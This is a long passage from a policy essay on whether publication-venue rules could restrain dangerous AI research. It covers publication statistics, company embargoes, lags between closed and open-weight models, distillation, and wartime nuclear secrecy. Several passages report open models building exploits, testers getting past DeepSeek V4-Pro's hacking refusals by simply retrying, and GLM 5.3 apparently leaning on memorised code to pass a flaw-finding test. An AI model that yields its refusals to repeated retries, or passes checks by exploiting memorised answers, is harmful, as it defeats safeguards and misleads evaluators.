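Defenders can learn from a conference paper, and a conference can restrict it, only if somebody submits it. Sceptics of venue rules think that much important AI research is never submitted. This is partly a question of quantity, which several groups have tried to measure. The broadest set of figures is in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey of the field, and both sides could cite it.

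### Papers, models and citations

Academia produced 68.1% of AI publications in 2024, while government institutions produced 12.4% and companies 11.5%. But of the 95 notable models released in 2025, 87 came from industry, five from companies and universities working together, and one from a university alone.

Stanford HAI took the two sets of figures from different databases. The papers come from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, which listed about 258,000 English-language AI publications for 2024. The sector shares leave out papers whose authors have no known affiliation, possibly a large number, since 39% of the 2024 papers had no known country. The models come from Epoch AI, whose researchers pick them by hand for advancing the state of the art, historical importance or high citation rates. Stanford HAI warns that this list is not a census. It probably favours large, expensive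 systems, which universities can't afford to build.

Counting papers gives a small variation on a known technique the same weight as a breakthrough. Citations should correct for that, so Stanford HAI also lists each year's 100 most-cited AI papers. Industry produced 17 of them in 2021, 19 in 2022 and only six in 2024, which looks like a sharp fall in companies' influence just as they came to dominate model development.

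Part of the explanation is that Stanford HAI counts in the six only papers that companies wrote without outside co-authors, and puts joint papers with universities in a separate category. Google contributed to seven of the 2024 papers, so at least one of those must have been a joint paper. Citations also take time to build up, so the list can change.

Researchers can only cite what they can read, so an important discovery that a company keeps to itself gets no citations. A fall from 17 to six is roughly what one would expect if companies were still making discoveries but had stopped writing them up. One would also expect it if they had started writing more papers with universities, and it isn't possible to tell from the figures which happened.

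The disclosure figures make the first explanation more plausible. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without training code, and only four with open-source training code. In 2020 the two groups were about the same size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, training data size or training duration of several of their largest models.

The best measure depends on the risk in question. The list of models is the better guide for a general training method that makes models more capable, because such a method has most of its effect when organisations with a lot of computing power use it, and those are now companies. The count of papers is more relevant for a trick that gets around one safety filter, or a better way to recognise faces, since a small university group can produce either. The citation ranking is a poor guide to danger in both cases,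 because it measures what other researchers found useful, and a paper that mainly helps fraudsters might hardly be cited.

### Conferences, journals and preprint archives

OpenAlex also sorts papers by where they appeared. For 2024 it lists about 124,000 in journals, 62,000 at conferences and 62,500 in repositories such as arXiv, with most of the rest in books. Journals and conferences together account for about 70% of the total. Stanford HAI's text gives journals alone 62.8%, but the numbers in its chart work out to 47%.

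Even if every journal and conference enforced the same rule perfectly, about 30% of AI papers would be outside it. Some papers now counted under repositories will be counted as journal or conference papers once they are published there, but by then they will already be public.

Company researchers still publish at conferences. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) find in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* that over 45% of AI conference papers have at least one industry author. This is far above the 11.5% in the AI Index, mainly because they count any paper with a single company author and because the AI Index also includes many journal articles.

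The share of AI conference papers with company involvement may have peaked. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) reports that, among almost 50,000 papers from ten leading conferences, the share acknowledging company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then slipped to 9% in 2022. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2024) found a similar pattern in the author affiliations on 20,549 papers from AAAI and IJCAI, two of the same ten conferences. Companies and universities wrote 1,919 of these papers together, and their share of the total grew until about 2020 or 2021 and has fallen since.

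Gnewuch and Ruas suspect that companies are moving to cheaper and faster outlets. Meta put its report on the Llama language model only on arXiv, and OpenAI put its GPT-4 report on its own website. A drop of two percentage points over two years, in data that ends in 2022, is weak evidence of such a shift, and Gnewuch and Ruas also mention the pandemic and corporate cost-cutting as possible causes. But companies seem to lose little by leaving the top conferences. Interest in company-funded papers kept growing while their number shrank, and Gnewuch and Ruas conclude that large technology firms no longer need those conferences to get cited.

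### Restrictions that companies impose on themselves

Companies have meanwhile begun to restrict publication themselves, as some people want conferences to do. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. According to The Next Web's summary of the report, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, which they said were meant to protect the company's lead. The policy included a six-month embargo on strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, according to Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026). DeepMind replied at the time that it was still committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider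 field.

People would notice if DeepMind stopped publishing. It was responsible for 12% of the most-cited AI papers of 2022, behind only Meta and the rest of Google, according to an analysis by the search start-up Zeta Alpha cited in Sifted.

The policy was reportedly motivated by competition and had little to do with preventing misuse. It may even have worked against safety in places. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the scientists said that DeepMind had also held back research showing weak results for Google's models or flaws in OpenAI's. Outsiders would want to read such papers before trusting a model, and a conference's ethics reviewers would have had no objection to them.

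Work from Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR), which had a reputation for openness, must now pass an additional review before publication, Huang and Weinberg reported in *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir*. Here too, the reported worry was that other companies could benefit. A Meta spokesperson denied that the company had prevented anyone from publishing, according to heise's *FAIR*. Some staff thought the review limited their scientific freedom. Yann LeCun, Meta's best-known AI researcher, considered stepping down, partly over a rival appointment, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*.

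Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* cites a Wired report that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing negative findings by its economists, such as data on jobs that AI might replace. At least two employees reportedly left over this.

The evidence for these policies comes from anonymous accounts, some of which the companies dispute. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, has confirmed the general direction. He told Albergotti (2026), in an interview for *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that because of commercial pressure "some of those things can't be shared quite as openly anymore", which he thought was a shame but understandable.

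A company embargo can restrict a result much more effectively than a conference rule. The employer controls the preprint, the code and the model as well as the conference paper, and it can withhold them before anyone outside the company knows the result exists. Companies could already use embargoes to hold back dangerous methods for safety reasons, but a conference can't make them do so, and its organizers wouldn't know which papers were missing.

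Research can get past even this stronger restriction when staff change jobs. Staff at leading laboratories told Albergotti that secrecy hardly affects progress, because people move so often that "the research might as well be published". Hassabis disagrees and thinks that less sharing has slowed the field, though he gave no figures. Nolan reports figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff through public information. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, about 60% took what they knew to three direct competitors: 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

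Zeki's researchers think that the publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to scientists. If so, the embargo limited what DeepMind published but made it more likely that departing scientists would spread its results. It is hard to be sure, because rivals were also offering these scientists very large cash sums and the chance of stock in companies about to go public, and DeepMind had shifted its work towards Google's commercial products.

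### From the conference to the company

People move from universities to companies too, and conferences influence who goes. Miserocchi and colleagues matched researchers' computer science papers to their online career profiles to get job histories for about 150,000 people. Among those who finished a doctorate in 2005, 5% worked at one of six big technology firms (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM) three years later, and 26% had a tenure-track university post, which can become permanent. For those who finished in 2020, the figures were 11% and 15%.

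They then asked whether getting a paper accepted causes such moves. ICLR suits the question because it publishes the referees' scores and final decision for every submission, including rejected ones. The sample was about 18,000 people who first submitted between 2017 and 2020. Simply comparing accepted and rejected authors would be misleading, since accepted authors wrote better papers and were already more likely to have worked at a big firm.

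Miserocchi and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed:

effect = (accepted after − accepted before) − (rejected after − rejected before)

Each term is the share of that group working at one of the six firms. Suppose none of the authors worked at these firms beforehand, and three years later 10% of the accepted authors and 6% of the rejected ones did. The estimated effect is then four percentage points. The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a hiring boom.

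This works only if the two groups' careers would have developed in parallel had the conference made no decision. That is unlikely for the raw groups, because the most common score was about 6.3 out of 10 for an accepted paper and 4.0 for a rejected one. Miserocchi and colleagues therefore gave each rejected author a weight of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the estimated chance that a paper with those scores, by an author with that background and job history, would be accepted. A rejected author with an 80% chance gets a weight of 4, and one with a 20% chance gets a weight of 0.25. They chose the estimates so that the weighted group of rejected authors matched the accepted group on average in scores, age, education, earlier publications and earlier jobs.

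For authors not already at one of the six firms, having a paper accepted raised the chance of working at one by 2.9 percentage points after a year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers, at 9.4 points by the third year.

The matching isn't perfect. Even after weighting, the accepted papers had a slightly higher average score, and the people who made the decisions may have noticed merits that recruiters would also have noticed. But acceptance also depends a good deal on luck. When NeurIPS had a second set of reviewers judge some of its papers in 2014, the second set rejected about 60% of the papers the first had accepted. The result seems believable to me as a rough estimate for the period before the boom in language models. The six firms don't include OpenAI or Anthropic.

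Supporters of venue restrictions can use this finding, because it shows that conferences have some influence over people who want to work in industry. When a conference rejects a paper on ethical grounds, its author loses a credential that big companies reward. But this influence is fairly weak. An effect of about five percentage points means that about one in twenty authors with an accepted paper gets a job at a big firm because of the acceptance.

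Five years after joining one of the six firms, researchers published 46% fewer AI papers a year than expected from the trend among those who took tenure-track posts. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that about 1,050 AI papers a year are missing as a result. They treat this estimate with caution because some researchers may have published unusually many papers beforehand to get hired. It is also small compared with the 258,000 AI publications of 2024, though the researchers who moved were more productive than most. They also became more likely to write highly cited AI papers after moving, so companies still publish some of their best work, but they choose which work to publish.

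Ideas move between universities and companies in both directions. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) compared the methods, tools and datasets in university and company papers on language processing from 2000 to 2022. The two became more alike, particularly after big technical changes, and the universities' lead weakened during those changes. Google researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. They posted it on arXiv in June 2017 and presented it at NeurIPS that December, so one of the most important results in AI did pass through an academic venue, but only six months after it became public. The paper was about machine translation, and no ethics panel would have had a reason to stop it.

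### From papers to surveillance patents

The best evidence that conference papers feed into harmful products comes from computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. A 2025 *Nature* study by Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues traced papers from CVPR, the field's main conference, to the patents that cite them. It covered more than 19,000 papers and 23,000 patents from 1990 to 2020, according to Nature Asia's press summary, *コンピューターサイエンス:コンピュータービジョンの研究が監視技術にどのように活用されているか* (2025). The number of papers that contributed to surveillance-related patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. In a random sample of 100 papers and patents, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about humans.

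Some of this evidence is weaker than it sounds. CVPR grew a great deal over those decades, so a fivefold rise in the number of papers need not mean a rise in their share. The category of extracting data about people also includes detecting pedestrians so that a car can brake. And a patent can cite a paper that its inventors barely used. Still, a large amount of computer vision work with an obvious potential for misuse went through one conference, which is the situation that supporters of venue rules have in mind.

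It is less clear what the conference could have done with its position. A method for finding people in a crowded street is useful to both the police and the makers of driverless cars, and reviewers see it years before anyone files a patent. The papers often refer to people as "objects", which makes it no easier to judge how a method will be used. If the conference had rejected every method that detects humans, it would have rejected much of the field.

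### How much a venue rule could touch

Conferences and journals have the most control over work by people outside industry, whose careers depend on publishing there. The table gives an estimate of the amount of such work, based on the AI Index figures. The last two rows count everything except work that companies produced alone.

| What counts as consequential | Year | Work within reach of a venue rule |
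|---|---|---|
| Any AI publication | 2024 | About 70% (the share in journals and at conferences) |
| The 100 most-cited papers | 2024 | Up to 94 of 100 |
| Notable models | 2025 | 8 of 95, plus any that companies choose to submit as papers |

The figures range from 8% to 94% because the rows measure different things. The second row is an upper limit, since some of those papers may have appeared only as preprints, and most of the others were probably online before a reviewer saw them. The last row is the most relevant to general methods that make the strongest models more capable, and it suggests that a venue rule could reliably apply to perhaps a tenth of that work. For applied research in computer vision, or for attacks on particular systems, the rule could apply to more than half. Even when the rule applies to a paper, it doesn't necessarily stop the results from spreading.

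None of these counts includes secret work. The laboratory in the earlier example, with its machine-written exercises for finding software flaws, would add one notable model without training code to the AI Index if it released the model, and nothing if it kept the model for its own engineers. Nobody outside the companies knows how many such results there are. Miserocchi and colleagues cite a nearly sixfold increase in patenting among researchers who move to industry, but this is only a hint, because patents are public and so don't measure trade secrets. Counting secret results could only lower the shares in the table, since none of them pass through academic venues.

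## How long a withheld AI result stays withheld

Companies sometimes withhold only part of a result. In several of these cases, it is clear when outsiders caught up, and the delay ranged from about four months to nearly two years. Matching a capability means having a model that does the same things about as well, while learning a method means knowing how to train such a model. Outsiders don't always do both at the same time.

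### GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text. The largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, could turn a short prompt about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes into a fairly coherent news story. OpenAI worried that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk, so it published only a paper, some of the code and a version with 117 million parameters. It withheld the larger versions, the dataset and the training code.

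The GPT-2 paper disclosed most of the method. According to Shevlane, the model relied on techniques that other researchers already knew and applied them at a larger scale. Reproducing it required public web text and roughly $25,000 to $50,000 of cloud computing.

In late May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI published Grover, the fake-news model, after about two months' work. They followed OpenAI in holding back the largest version, but they released their training code and sent the model to researchers who asked for it by email. The lead author vetted them by searching for their names on Google.

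In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the largest GPT-2 and planned to put it online. The work had taken about 200 hours and computing power that he valued at $43,000, which Google gave him free. OpenAI's head of policy told him how propagandists might use the model, but he still leaned towards releasing it. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make superintelligent AI safe, conceded that releasing GPT-2 would do little direct harm but said that laboratories needed to get used to caution before they built something more dangerous. Leahy changed his mind at once. His model turned out to be much weaker than the original.

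By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet published a full-size version. The chip maker NVIDIA had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and published its code but not its parameters. OpenAI had no authority over these groups, unlike the governments that kept nuclear fission research secret in wartime. Shevlane thinks companies cooperated partly because they already review their researchers' papers before publication and employ public relations staff who fear bad headlines. Universities have much less power to stop their researchers from publishing.

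The two Brown University students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, posted their 1.5-billion-parameter model on 22 August. On standard tests it generally did slightly worse than the largest GPT-2 and better than the second-largest, which OpenAI had released two days earlier. Google gave them $500,000 worth of free computing power, but they used most of it on nine further training runs that turned out worse than their first. Gokaslan thought a patient person could have done the job for less than $10,000. He thought Google's motive was commercial, because code written for its chips brings customers to its cloud service. Salesforce released a slightly larger model in September, and OpenAI released the full GPT-2 on 5 November.

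Shevlane calls the staged release a "partial success", because a malicious person could not have downloaded a similar model for four to seven months. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI explains that it released the model in stages to leave time for analysing risks and benefits. Some of that analysis was useful. Researchers at Cornell found that people rated the credibility of the largest model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down and 6.07 for the size below that, so the final release added little credibility. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, but OpenAI had estimated that a working detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

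OpenAI learned from the delay that detection would be hard, but did not produce a reliable detector. It also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". We cannot tell whether the delay prevented misuse or few people would have misused GPT-2 anyway.

GPT-3 stayed out of circulation for much longer than its predecessor, GPT-2, mainly because it was expensive to train. OpenAI published a paper about it in May 2020 and began selling access the following month without releasing the parameters. Training it took more than 100 times as much computation as training GPT-2. Other researchers could read how OpenAI had trained it, but few had the chips and engineers to do the same, and in February 2022 Shevlane could still find no downloadable equivalent.

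### o1 and R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, but it did not publish the details of its training method. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users and showed them a summary instead. The withheld information was valuable. The best scores on Epoch AI's index of general ability have risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason in this way.

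On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, with a paper that explained how to train one. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, reports that R1 matched several of o1-preview's test scores about 4.3 months after o1-preview reached them.

DeepSeek started with an ordinary language model and had it attempt mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. It rewarded correct attempts, and over many rounds the model learned to write longer chains of reasoning and revisit its mistakes. DeepSeek then used written examples and more training to make the reasoning easier to read. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper in September 2025, eight months after the model became available for anyone to download.

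OpenAI's launch had already shown everybody that the approach worked, so this was not strictly an independent rediscovery. But there is fairly good evidence that DeepSeek worked out the method itself. An experimental version, R1-Zero, learned to reason from rewards alone, without worked examples to imitate, and OpenAI's hidden reasoning would have been hard to copy in any case. Moonshot, another Chinese company, described a similar method for its own model within days of R1's release, which suggests that several groups could work out the method once they knew the approach worked.

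It is harder to say how much of R1's ability came from copying, and OpenAI's and DeepSeek's accounts could both be true. OpenAI told the Financial Times it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models. During the review for *Nature*, DeepSeek denied that R1 had been trained on reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its starting model had been trained on a great deal of web text, some of it written by other AI systems.

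The table compares the three cases.

| Model | What OpenAI withheld | Comparable model to download | Working method in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | Larger versions, dataset, training code | After about 6 months | From the first day |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | The model | None after 21 months | In outline, from the first day |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | The model, its raw reasoning and the training recipe | After about 4 months | After about 4 months, from DeepSeek |

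OpenAI kept the method secret only in the last case, and that was where others caught up fastest. Three cases are too few to prove anything, and the field had far more money and chips in 2024 than in 2020. Still, they fit the view that the expense of training does more than secrecy about the method to keep others from matching a capability. They also show that if a conference had refused the GPT-3 paper, it would have withheld a method that most readers couldn't use.

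### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI has estimated the delay across many models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. In October 2025 it measured the time between any model first reaching a given score and an open-weight model reaching it. The average lag was about three and a half months, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag had varied a lot. In 2024 Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 was rated level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini.

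Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if the remaining difference in scores was too small to be statistically significant. For example, it counted DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, as having caught up with GPT-4, which scored 126, after about 14 months.

In May 2026 Epoch AI used a different procedure and estimated an average lag of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Because the scores are noisy, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results and counted the two models as tied if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If Epoch had required the open model to score higher outright, the average would have been six months.

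The estimated lag for a single model depends heavily on what counts as catching up. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a score of 151.6, on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 153.7 in December, with wide margins of uncertainty on all three. Kimi K2.6 was a little over four months behind if it counts as level with GPT-5.2, and at least five months behind if it has to beat both earlier scores.

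The difference in points also suggests a longer lag. Open-weight models trailed by 8 points on average, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The best models gain 14 points a year, so they take about seven months to gain 8.

Epoch AI found a longer lag in hacking. Its cyber index combines about fifteen benchmarks, which it says mostly measure how well a model can build an exploit, a working attack on a flaw. According to its *Open-weight models* page, the best open-weight model in October 2026 was GLM 5.3, which scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

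The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a slightly shorter lag in July, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It tested two open-weight models, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and put them four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM 5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI gave the simulated attack less weight because it had fewer tests of that kind. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also judged GLM 5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

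AISI warned that its figures might not hold for the big jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. Results from Anthropic suggest that open models quickly matched part of that jump. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM 5.3, released in August, built working attacks on the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The lag was about four months, but on a single benchmark chosen by Anthropic, a competitor that wanted to draw attention to the risk.

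### Why the estimates differ

The WeirdML team's analysis produced the longest estimate. For each of 17 benchmarks, the team set score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and counted the months between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. Open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't download. The lag was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

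Public benchmark questions can end up in a model's training data, or developers can tune a model until it does well on them. Epoch suspects that developers of open models do more of this, and says its estimate may be too short as a result. Its index includes many public benchmarks, which helps explain why it arrived at four months.

Tests of hacking have a related problem. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM 5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that code the model had memorised contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can find a planted flaw by looking for the change, but this would not help it find a real flaw that has been there from the start. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in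 closed models, so memorisation can make every model look more dangerous without necessarily changing the gap between them.

Other errors make the lag look longer than it is. People who run private benchmarks often use outside companies to host the open models, and those companies sometimes run them badly. OpenAI also funded one of the private benchmarks, FrontierMath, and has access to most of its problems, which could raise its own models' scores. The private benchmarks are probably still the better guide to unfamiliar work, but the true lag on such work may be somewhat shorter than eight to ten months.

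All of these measurements start the clock when a company releases a model. The company had the model before then, and Epoch notes that leading laboratories don't always release their most capable ones. The full delay is:

full delay = time the company kept the model to itself + measured lag

If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open equivalent appears four months after the release, outsiders were seven months behind. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that GPT-3 "existed for a long time before the paper came out". If the company never releases the model, no benchmark can show how far ahead the company is.

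A capability can also spread through models that are not open-weight. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models that scored between 153 and 157 on Epoch's index between November 2025 and February 2026. A company's lead over its closest rivals is therefore often shorter than its lead over open-weight models.

### Capability without a paper

Distillation lets a developer match a capability of another company's stronger model without learning how that company trained it. The developer collects the stronger model's answers, discards the poor ones, and trains its own model to produce the rest. If the stronger model shows its reasoning, the developer can train on that too, which is one reason for a company to hide the reasoning.

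Restrictions on publication venues don't prevent distillation, in which one model is trained on another's answers, because nobody needs to write or read a paper to do it. A company can look for suspicious accounts and close them, but it can't sell access to a model without showing customers its answers, so it can prevent distillation completely only by keeping the model to itself.

The Next Web reported that on 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service forbid using their models' answers to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that, in July talks with the United States, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique.

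One unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Epoch's estimates of training computation are consistent with either explanation. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 6 × 10^24 operations. The model scored within two points of GPT-5, which took perhaps 7 × 10^25 operations, though that figure is speculative. Moonshot may have needed less computation because it trained the model on a stronger model's answers, or because it used better methods, many of which Chinese companies publish.

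R1 is evidence against the strongest version of the American claim, because DeepSeek published a method that other researchers could try. GLM 5.3's results on Chrome may also be evidence against it, because Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview, which would have made that model hard to distil. But Z.ai could still have learned a lot from the weaker models that Anthropic and OpenAI sell to everyone.

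If Chinese developers catch up mostly through distillation, a company can lengthen the lag by guarding its API and hiding its models' reasoning. Those measures will achieve much less if the developers mostly find the methods themselves.

### What a few months are worth

A delay of a few months helps most when defenders can use the time, as Mozilla did with its early access to Claude Mythos Preview. A delay also postpones a release that nobody can undo, and the safeguards in downloaded copies offer little protection. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

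Many defenders are slower than Mozilla. Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety group SaferAI, notes in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a ransomware gang changes its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. A four-month delay still helps the hospital. Suppose it needs twelve months to replace its vulnerable equipment and starts when a dangerous closed model appears. It is exposed for twelve months if criminals can download an equivalent the same day, and for eight if they have to wait four months. A browser maker that needs one month to fix its product gains only one month from the same delay, but it is fully protected.

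The delay helps the hospital only if it starts preparing at the beginning, so somebody has to tell it what is coming. If the company also keeps the capability secret from defenders, the delay passes without anyone preparing.

Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, makes the best case against withholding models. He argues that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more, so defenders gain more than attackers from having good models early. His company relied on an open-weight model while under attack, which supports his argument. Papadatos calls the argument overstated and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" at all. Delangue's argument is stronger for a bank with its own security team than for the hospital, which would probably have to wait for someone else to build and install the defence.

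Neither argument helps much with a general increase in capability. The OpenAI employee who told Shevlane about the delay of the GPT-3 paper said, "it's months, it doesn't really count." The delay was also stressful, because a rival could have published first at any moment.

These delays don't accumulate, either. If open models stay four months behind the best models, defenders get four months' notice of each new capability, however many results companies withhold. If the best models start to improve faster, defenders will have more to prepare for in the same four months.

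## What happened when other fields restricted publication

Physicists, virologists and cryptographers have also tried to withhold results, some with more authority behind them than OpenAI had with GPT-2. Their attempts differ in who the rules did and didn't cover, how the results got out, and what extended the rules beyond academic journals.

### Szilard's scheme of 1939

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. If each split released enough neutrons to split more nuclei, a chain reaction would follow, and possibly a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis and was living in New York, had worried about such a reaction since 1933. In early 1939 he tried to keep Germany from learning whether fission released enough neutrons to cause one.

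*Scientists with a secret* reconstructs the scheme from letters, cables and interviews. Authors would still send papers to journals, which would certify who had found what first but would not print a paper until it was certain to do no harm. Meanwhile, the authors would share manuscripts with cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark. Two leading British physicists promised support, and a group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers. Szilard's circle also brought in John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, because he handled nearly every important American physics paper.

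Only two groups were then running the crucial experiment, one at Columbia University in New York and one under Frédéric Joliot in Paris. Joliot's group had already reported in *Nature* in mid-March that fission releases neutrons. In early April it refused a request from Szilard's friends to withhold further results and sent *Nature* an estimate of how many neutrons, which the journal published on 22 April. The Columbia physicists gave up on secrecy and asked the *Physical Review* to print the papers they had been holding back.

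The French had several reasons for refusing, most of which AI researchers still use. They believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep an agreement without precedent. They thought nuclear power was much closer than a bomb, and that publishing first would make it easier to raise money for it. They also expected that private copies passed around four countries would reach Germany anyway. A press release had wrongly announced that an American group had beaten them to the discovery. And the request seemed to come from two refugees with little standing. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia, had told Szilard the idea was "Nuts!" and had written to Joliot about the competition without mentioning secrecy.

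The US government's official account of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes Joliot's refusal to one letter in the *Physical Review*, sent before all the Americans had joined. It also counts Fermi among those who pressed for restrictions. Weart's version is more convincing on both points because it draws on the cables and the French team's recollections. Fermi argued against secrecy and went along with it only because a majority wanted it.

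The agreement to withhold results covered every group but one, and in April 1939 that group published the number of neutrons released per fission. After the paper appeared, German physicists wrote to the education ministry and the War Office about uranium, and a British physicist decided to warn the government in London. Soviet physicists may have written similar letters for the same reason.

### The journals' agreement of 1940

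War changed physicists' minds about publishing, though slowly in the United States, which was still neutral. Szilard asked the *Physical Review* to hold his own paper on nuclear reactors and persuaded a graduate student to hold back a thesis that was already in proof. He also suggested paying young physicists extra for not publishing, since they were giving up the chance to make a reputation. When he asked Fermi to withhold a measurement of how many neutrons carbon absorbs, Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague at Columbia took Szilard's side.

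The carbon measurement is the best example in these fields of a withheld detail that mattered. A reactor needs a material to slow its neutrons, and the measurement showed that carbon would work. German scientists later measured carbon themselves, got the wrong answer, and switched to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war, though nobody can check that. The conditions were unusually good for secrecy, because the dangerous part was a single number that was hard to measure, and the Germans had no reason to doubt their own result.

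Another detail slipped through on 15 June 1940, when the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists describing the first step towards making plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. They had not seen the link to weapons. Physicists protested from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who sat on a National Academy of Sciences committee, proposed that editors send him any papers they had doubts about publishing. He would circulate them to a subcommittee on uranium, which would tell the editors whether to publish. The editors agreed to the arrangement, which the Smyth Report calls "purely voluntary", and within a few weeks the committee controlled what American journals printed about fission.

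Breit had no more legal power than Szilard, but he succeeded where Szilard had failed. France was collapsing, which persuaded people who would have refused six months earlier. Breit also spoke for a national academy and promised to publish the papers eventually with their original dates. His committee had less and less to do, because most American physicists soon went to work on secret government projects and stopped writing for journals. Their employers extended the rule beyond journals.

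Tate kept the promise about credit. According to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024), he sent 18 withheld letters and articles to press in March 1946. They included a report of the discovery of plutonium, which the *Physical Review* had received in January 1941. Two of its authors shared a Nobel Prize in 1951, so the five-year delay had not deprived them of credit. Before printing, Tate asked Richard Tolman, who had chaired the bomb project's declassification committee, whether publication was proper. Tolman advised consulting someone, but said that neither authors nor editors were legally required to.

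### What Soviet physicists learned from the silence

American scientific bodies were open about restricting publication. TIME magazine reported during the war that the National Academy of Sciences had announced "voluntary censorship" of scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* now had so little to print that it came out once a month instead of twice.

Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron, got hold of some recent foreign journals while serving as a Red Army officer. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* recounts that he found no articles on nuclear subjects in them, concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a weapon, and wrote to Stalin in 1942 to urge a Soviet programme. Flyorov's own discovery had also drawn no American response, which a Soviet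 writer quoted by JF Ptak Science Books called one of the things that convinced the Soviets.

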